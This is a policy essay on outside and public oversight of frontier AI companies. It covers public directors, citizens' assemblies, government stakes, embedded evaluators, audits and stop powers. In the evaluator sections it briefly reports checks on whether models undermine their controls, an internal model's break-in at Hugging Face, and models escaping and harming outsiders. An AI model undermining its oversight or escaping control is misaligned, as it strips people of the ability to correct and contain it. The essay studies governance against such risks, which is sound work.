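If employees can't reliably represent the public, a company could have directors whose only job is to do so. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI plan of Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, would make every frontier developer a public benefit corporation and put "50%+1" of its board under democratic control. That majority could dismiss the chief executive or halt a release without anyone else's agreement.

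The plan's effect would then depend on how those directors got their seats. The plan cites the Federal Reserve's public-interest directors as a precedent, but they are a rather discouraging one. Each of the twelve regional Reserve Banks has nine directors, six of whom are supposed to represent the public. The region's commercial banks elect three of those six, along with three directors to represent the banks themselves, so the industry chooses two-thirds of the board. The Federal Reserve's governors appoint the other three.

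For decades the US president could appoint 5 of the 18 directors of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company. President George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004, the year regulators found serious accounting violations there, and the government had to take the company over in 2008. This suggests that a minority of public directors, whom a president can stop appointing, won't do much. It doesn't show that public directors are worse than ordinary ones, because Fannie Mae's other directors did no better.

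A board majority appointed by the president would be dangerous because it would have real power. Trump claimed credit for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia, though he had appointed none of the directors who voted for it. If he could appoint most of a frontier developer's board, he could ask his appointees for a model that favors him or a friendlier chief executive, without having to lobby anyone by phone.

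### Citizens' assemblies and public input

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot, like jurors, rather than elected or appointed. They hear evidence, discuss it over several weekends and vote on recommendations. Because nobody can campaign for a place, an interest group has little chance of filling the assembly with its supporters, though whoever writes the briefing papers may still influence the recommendations.

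AI companies have tried milder forms of public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a set of principles, which overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own, and trained a small experimental model on them. This model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's principles and showed less social bias. Anthropic never sold it, but in 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on being accessible to people with disabilities, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

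In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of gathering public views. In August 2025, it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the company's written rules for that behavior. Where the answers differed from the Model Spec, OpenAI adopted some changes and deferred or rejected others.

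The participants in these experiments had some effect on how chatbots answer questions. They had no effect on whether a company trains a more dangerous model or when it releases one, because they weren't asked about those decisions. Each company also decided which of the public's suggestions to accept. The companies therefore consulted the public but were not accountable to it by Bovens's definition.

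The same distinction arose with two national citizens' assemblies, neither of which could make binding decisions. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion. It succeeded because politicians let voters make the final decision, in a referendum that passed with 66 percent. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised 150 citizens that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter", then dropped or diluted many of them.

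*Democratic AI to serve the public*, from the organization One Project, proposes a Global AI Assembly in which citizens chosen by lot from around the world would help set binding rules for AI, including safety standards. The assembly would need governments or companies to enforce those rules, and few governments seem likely to give randomly chosen citizens that much power.

A single company could bind itself more easily, by giving an assembly of ordinary people the kind of stock that lets Anthropic's trust elect directors. Members who meet a few times a year couldn't judge whether a particular model is safe to release, but they could decide how large a chance of disaster the public should have to accept in return for the benefits, a question developers have mostly avoided. The answer depends more on values than on technical skill, and the people who would bear the risk seem better placed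 to give it than those who would profit.

### Stakes without control, and control without a stake

Shareholders normally get a share of both the profits and the votes, but a government can negotiate for either one separately. Two US deals in 2025 took nearly opposite approaches.

In August 2025 the US government got 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which came from grants that Intel had yet to receive. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* put the stake at roughly $41 billion in October 2026, down from a peak of $61 billion. The government took no board seats and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so taxpayers have almost no say in what Intel does.

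Two months earlier, the government had approved Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in exchange for a golden share, a single share that pays nothing but carries veto rights. US Steel needs the government's consent to move its headquarters, shift production abroad or close certain plants early, and the government appoints one director. In September 2025 US Steel reversed a plan to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after the commerce secretary warned that Trump would use the veto.

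For AI safety, the golden share is much more interesting than the Intel stake. A public body could hold one at OpenAI that blocked any weakening of the foundation's powers, or one at Anthropic that protected the trust. It would cost taxpayers nothing, and stockholders would lose very little if the vetoes were narrow. But the US Steel version has a serious flaw, because the company's charter gives the veto to Trump personally while he is president and to government departments only afterwards. A president could use a broader veto over AI to bargain for favors.

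Most current proposals for AI companies are closer to the Intel case. OpenAI suggested in April 2026 that the government create a public wealth fund, which would hold a mix of investments and give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested that each leading developer contribute 5 percent of its equity. Anthropic was not part of such talks, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI as Trump explores AI equity plan* (Thubron, 2026).

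Anthropic announced its own version in October. Under its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to a fund for public purposes, if stockholders approved, and the board could add 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. The fund's potential size depends on details Anthropic had yet to settle, including how to count these increases. If the company's value grew tenfold from the baseline, the fund could reach 15 percent with each increase counted from the previous one, or 41 percent with every increase counted from the baseline.

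Either way, the public wouldn't control the fund. It is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so Anthropic would decide who gets the money. Delaware law also generally stops a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* found that the companies hadn't resolved who would choose the beneficiaries.

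Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public, and promised every child in America one SpaceX share in 2027. Reuters estimated that giving shares to 72 million children would cost him about $11 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price Promise* (2026). If those shares carry one vote each and most of Musk's carry ten, the children would together hold about 0.1 percent of the votes.

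Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes that a limited public stake could give companies political cover, since they could say they were returning some of what they take. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may also want insurance against regulation. That suspicion is reasonable because a government that profits from a company has a reason to regulate it lightly. A 5 percent stake would create this conflict of interest without giving the government control of the company.

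### Half of every company

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both profits and control. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would make every company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue give half of its stock to a public fund by issuing new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and a 10 percent stake would become 5 percent.

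| Arrangement | Public's financial stake | Public's control |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% | No board seats |
| US Steel, 2025 | None | Vetoes over some decisions, and one director |
| Anthropic's planned fund | 5% at first, for uses Anthropic chooses | None |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | Half of the votes, and as many directors as they can elect |

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint them for five years, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Presidents have contested such limits on removal, so this one might not hold. The commissioners would have to publish their votes at least every quarter, which is more than Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's foundation do.

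The fund would get half of each class of stock. At Anthropic, that includes the class that elects the trust's directors, so neither the trust nor the fund could fill those seats alone, and the bill has no evident way of breaking the tie. The founders' 61 percent of the general vote would shrink to about 30 percent. Even if every other private stockholder sided with them, they would have only half of the votes and couldn't pass anything the commission opposed. The bill would apparently also force Amazon and Google to sell their Anthropic shares, because no firm with another line of business could own part of an AI company.

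In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Bernie Sanders says of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". But the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that coordinates how rival companies compete. If the commission told all the companies to delay their next models together, they could argue that it had broken this rule. It might then have to slow down one company at a time, which would mostly help the others.

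Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent a year, which is $350 billion, or more than $1,000 per person. Under the bill, these payments can't require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the cash would have to come from dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, far more than they pay now.

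American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects that the plan would slow innovation. For people who fear the current pace, the greater concern is that the plan could discourage safety rules by giving the public a financial reason to oppose them. Once people receive these checks, a safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10 percent would cost the fund $700 billion and eventually cost each person about $100 a year. The commission is supposed to protect public safety, but all 340 million people it acts for would be investors in AI.

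Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027. It is still the only prominent US proposal that specifies how the public would take a controlling position in these companies.

### The case against answering to everyone

Another weakness of the bill, and one that worries critics of ordinary corporate reform, is that the commission's directors could defend almost any vote. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, with no order of priority, and nobody could challenge them in court for having pursued one of those goals. A director could justify releasing a model early because it helps solvency and competition, or delaying it because that helps safety.

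In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021), the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk and his colleague Roberto Tallarita argue that corporate leaders won't use their own judgment to serve everyone the company affects, because stockholders still elect the directors and companies pay both directors and executives largely in stock. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, committing themselves to all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the signatories' companies whether their boards had approved the commitment, and one of the 48 that answered said yes.

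Stockholders also find it harder to hold leaders to account when those leaders can invoke several interests. The Council of Institutional Investors, which later objected to SpaceX's share structure, responded to the 2019 statement by warning that "accountability to everyone means accountability to no one." Bebchuk and Tallarita add that such promises can delay the laws that would really protect people. An AI developer that describes itself as serving humanity may persuade legislators that they can put off such laws.

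Defenders of stakeholder governance have a fair reply. Wachtell Lipton's *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020) restates the law firm's long-held view that companies need to stop putting stockholders first. The firm is best known for defending boards against hostile investors, so it has an interest in giving directors more freedom. Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout made a more careful argument in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999). They argue that a company depends on people who commit money or years of work that they can't easily get back. These people will commit less if one group can later take all the gains, so they all benefit from a board that no single group controls and that can settle their disputes.

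Blair and Stout explain why staff, lenders and stockholders might accept an independent board. Their theory gives such a board less reason to protect the public. A person whom an AI system might injure has committed nothing to the company and can't threaten to withhold anything from it, so the board can ignore her as long as it keeps its contributors happy.

Bebchuk and Tallarita's objection is strongest against boards that owe duties to everyone but are elected by stockholders. It is much weaker if a group can elect and remove its own directors, because those directors then answer to that group. German employees can recall a representative by a three-quarters vote. Warren's bill contains both kinds of reform. Its duty to consider all stakeholders would probably change little, for the reasons Bebchuk and Tallarita give, but employees would elect their own directors.

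Under Sanders's bill, however, the public would choose directors only indirectly. Voters choose the president and the senators, who choose the commissioners, who choose the directors. A voter angry about a reckless release might have to wait years for the commissioner responsible to leave, and would be choosing a president mainly for other reasons. Public directors whom the president appoints have the same problem. Anthropic's fund and the Intel stake don't give the public the power to remove anyone.

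A citizens' assembly could make removing trustees more direct without taking over the company. Anthropic could require each of its trustees to win the assembly's approval when their one-year terms end, after the assembly questions them in public about what they had asked the company's directors to do. If the assembly rejected three of the five, the majority that chooses most of the board would change. Trustees who had been passive for a year would have to explain why, and assembly members, chosen by lot, would have no seat of their own to protect. But they might reject good trustees for bad reasons, or approve everyone because the trustees know more than they do. Anthropic would also have to agree to this, and an American assembly would still leave out most of the people its models could harm.

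## Proposals for overseers outside the company

A citizens' assembly could vet Anthropic's trustees only if Anthropic agreed to it. Most outside overseers that technology companies have accepted so far also depended on the company's consent. Once a company consents, how much an overseer can do depends on who chooses and pays it, what it may see, and whether it can stop anything or publish what it finds.

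### Ethics boards that could only advise

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Google had chosen every member and could end the council at any time.

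When Google bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never disclosed the board's members. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, because they thought no single company should control the kind of AI they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that a board mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's ethics instead. The founders had little to bargain with, because Google already owned and funded DeepMind.

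Advisers can still embarrass a company by resigning. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-armed drones a few weeks after its AI ethics board had voted 8 to 4 against a more limited trial. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. But advisers can resign only once, and the company then has fewer critics inside.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has much more power than these ethics boards had. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for it in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The company chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose other early members, but it can't dismiss a member over a ruling.

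Meta must obey its Oversight Board's orders to remove or restore a post unless doing so would break the law. The board's wider recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta did. Meta refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

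*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta has wholly or partly adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations. That is a respectable record, although partial adoption can mean very little. Meta also keeps the largest decisions for itself. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized Meta for acting hastily but couldn't reverse either change. Meta can't take back the money in the board's trust, but the board will eventually need more, which Meta can decline to provide.

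Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos are members of the board, so they have an interest in the reputation of its model of oversight, though they describe the board as "far from perfect". In July 2026 they recommended that AI companies set up independent bodies with irrevocable funding and members from around the world. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. The bodies would publish reasons for their decisions. Some decisions would bind the company, and it would have to respond publicly to the rest. The bodies would judge the company by standards it can't change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law.

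Most of this would improve on what AI companies have now. But human rights law is more helpful for deciding whether to delete a post than for deciding how much risk of a catastrophic cyberattack the public should accept. The board normally allows itself up to 90 days for a case, which would have been far too slow for the Hugging Face break-in. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, so Meta's obedience to the board is weak evidence that a developer would obey an order to hold back a model worth billions.

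### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The case for doing so is that many dangers arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo does this work and benefits if companies agree to it, but it is right about the incident, since the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

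Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun hosting outside evaluators, starting with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, says that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

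Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, though METR has no power to stop a model. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the hidden text. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, so these terms may be a concession.

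Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will see more and will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions they can contest.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own stock in the company or depend on it financially. METR meets that standard fairly well because it raises its own money. In August it reported that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months.

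Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as another evaluator, meets it less well. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture and acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a commercial partnership to bring Anthropic's models to its clients, so a harsh finding could put both its evaluation fees and that partnership at risk.

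### OpenAI's narrower pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four study how AI models behave or work internally.

Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it seems more like a contractor than an overseer.

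This is much less than employee-level access. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it selects the staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but other critics make the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. This rule is unlikely to reassure employees who distrust managers.

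Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Even with these protections, if an employee told Apollo about something like the May warning that OpenAI mishandled, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

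In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. Balesni had watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's promise. OpenAI replied to critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

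Outside investigators would benefit from more time as well as more access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, their team had only six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Apollo's four months should allow more careful work, but they won't end until about March 2027.

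### The White House accord and state audits

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI already had a safety committee with power to halt a release, so it probably had to change little to meet the committee provision.

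Anthropic described the commitment as working with outside "auditors or evaluators", who do different jobs. An auditor checks whether a company followed its rules, while an evaluator tests what its models do. A company with weak rules could pass an audit and still release a dangerous model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs carry out part of the commitment, but either company could end its program without breaking a law.

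State law is starting to remove companies' choice over whether to be audited. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and California plans a register of AI auditors. A register should make auditors easier to identify, but it won't make them independent if the companies still choose and pay them. The Illinois audits are more than a year away, so it's too early to know whether they will find problems that voluntary evaluators miss.

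### A supervisor who can say stop

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators lack what makes a bank supervisor effective. Banks can't stop paying their supervisor after a disagreement, and the supervisor can progress from questions to warnings to orders. The paper asks every developer to answer three questions in public:

1. Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
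2. Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

Under the paper's test, each answer must name a decision owner and include a date, a checkable number and a tested stop. A company that has never tested its stop may say so, which is more useful than describing its procedures. METR's work at Anthropic meets the requirement for a date but has no stop.

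One proposal would give an outside team employee-level access, money from a pool that all participating developers pay into, and power to halt three kinds of action: training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the company's board and finally to an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

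For the third question, developers would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose a company finishes a model every month, but a review takes two months and the team can do only one at a time. After a year, the company has built 12 models and the team has reviewed six. The company should therefore also commit in advance to which checks must finish before its next step. Neither measure proves a model is safe, since a long review can still be poor.

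Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to begin by publishing their answers, which they can do without anyone's permission. A contract would come next, and then legislation. They illustrate the design with fifty older examples, from football referees to the two-key rule for nuclear weapons, but concede that these are not evidence that it would work for AI. Three of the four authors also develop tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the design.

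The proposed independent body would receive unresolved safety concerns, and only it could extend an emergency stop. But the outline describes five to seven members who judge companies' written answers and don't evaluate models. They would need a technical staff before they could sensibly decide whether to extend a stop.

### Private regulators that companies choose

Dean Ball worries that a single regulator would be slow and that lawsuits would produce unpredictable rules. His paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a government commission should license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models couldn't sue it for damages unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly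 negligent.

Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone, whose providers generally aren't liable when customers use them to commit crimes. The comparison is weaker for a model that can plan a cyberattack for someone who couldn't plan one alone, because the model supplies some of the skill as well as the means. Ball would keep developers liable for their own use of models, including when an internal model escapes and harms outsiders, so OpenAI would have had no protection from liability over Hugging Face.

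Competition would let these bodies try different methods, such as using AI to monitor AI. It could also let developers shop for the most lenient one. Ball's remedy is that the commission could revoke a negligent body's license, which would remove the protection from every company it had certified. Suppose five companies use the same lax body, and each has a 2 percent chance a year of causing a disaster that costs the body its license. If these risks are independent, each company's chance of losing its protection is

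1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent.

A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier that attracts reckless ones. But the more companies a certifier certifies, the more disruption a revocation would cause, and the less likely the commission is to order one.

### Capture, secrecy and the right to leave

The table compares these proposals with three bodies that already exist.

| Overseer | Who chooses and pays it | What it may see | What it can stop | What it can publish |
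|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first leaders and funds the trust | Information about its cases | Individual posts, or their removal | Reasoned decisions |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it, but it raises its own money | Nearly what risk staff see | Nothing | Findings, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it | Selected models, data and staff | Nothing | Two reports, with redactions |
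| Supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | A pooled fund pays it, and the company can't dismiss it | What an employee sees | Listed training runs, releases and uses of agents | Overrides and limits on its access |
| Private body proposed by Ball | The developer picks it from a licensed list | What its audits require | A company's certificate | Its standards, and whatever else it chooses |

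A company would find it harder to capture the pooled supervisor, because it couldn't punish an unwelcome finding by withholding a fee. Rosenbacke and colleagues would cap each contributor's share of the independent body's funding at 20 percent, so it would need at least five contributors. There are few frontier developers, so investors would probably have to contribute too. The supervisor would still need people who understand frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Ball's proposal has the same problem, and he suggests limiting how many staff may come from the industry and requiring staff to sell their shares in it. His proposal deals less well with a private regulator's need to be chosen by developers.

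Rosenbacke and colleagues would require more disclosure than Ball. The supervisor would read a full record of each important decision, including the names of employees who objected. The public would get a summary identifying who made the decision and whether anyone had challenged it. A company could hide details for a stated reason and period, but not the existence of the record. Ball leaves his private bodies largely free to decide how they work, so one might publish its audits while another kept them confidential. Either system needs some confidentiality, because a published report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals.

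Neither proposal can easily stop a company from leaving. If a developer expects a 1 percent chance each year of a $10 billion judgment over misuse, Ball's protection is worth about $100 million a year to it. If it could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model its certifier had rejected, it would do better to give up the certificate. Ball's system is voluntary by design, though customers and insurers might make leaving more expensive by insisting on certification.

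Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a contract may not hold when it is most needed, because a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They suggest that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers refuse to deal with unsupervised companies. The cloud providers would have conflicts of interest, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in the developers and build competing models. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose delaying the binding stops until a set number of developers have signed, so that none has to accept them alone. That is fair to the first company to sign, but it lets the others block the stops by refusing to sign. A legislature can make an overseer compulsory, as Illinois has done with audits, but somebody would still need the power to stop a dangerous model if an auditor found one.
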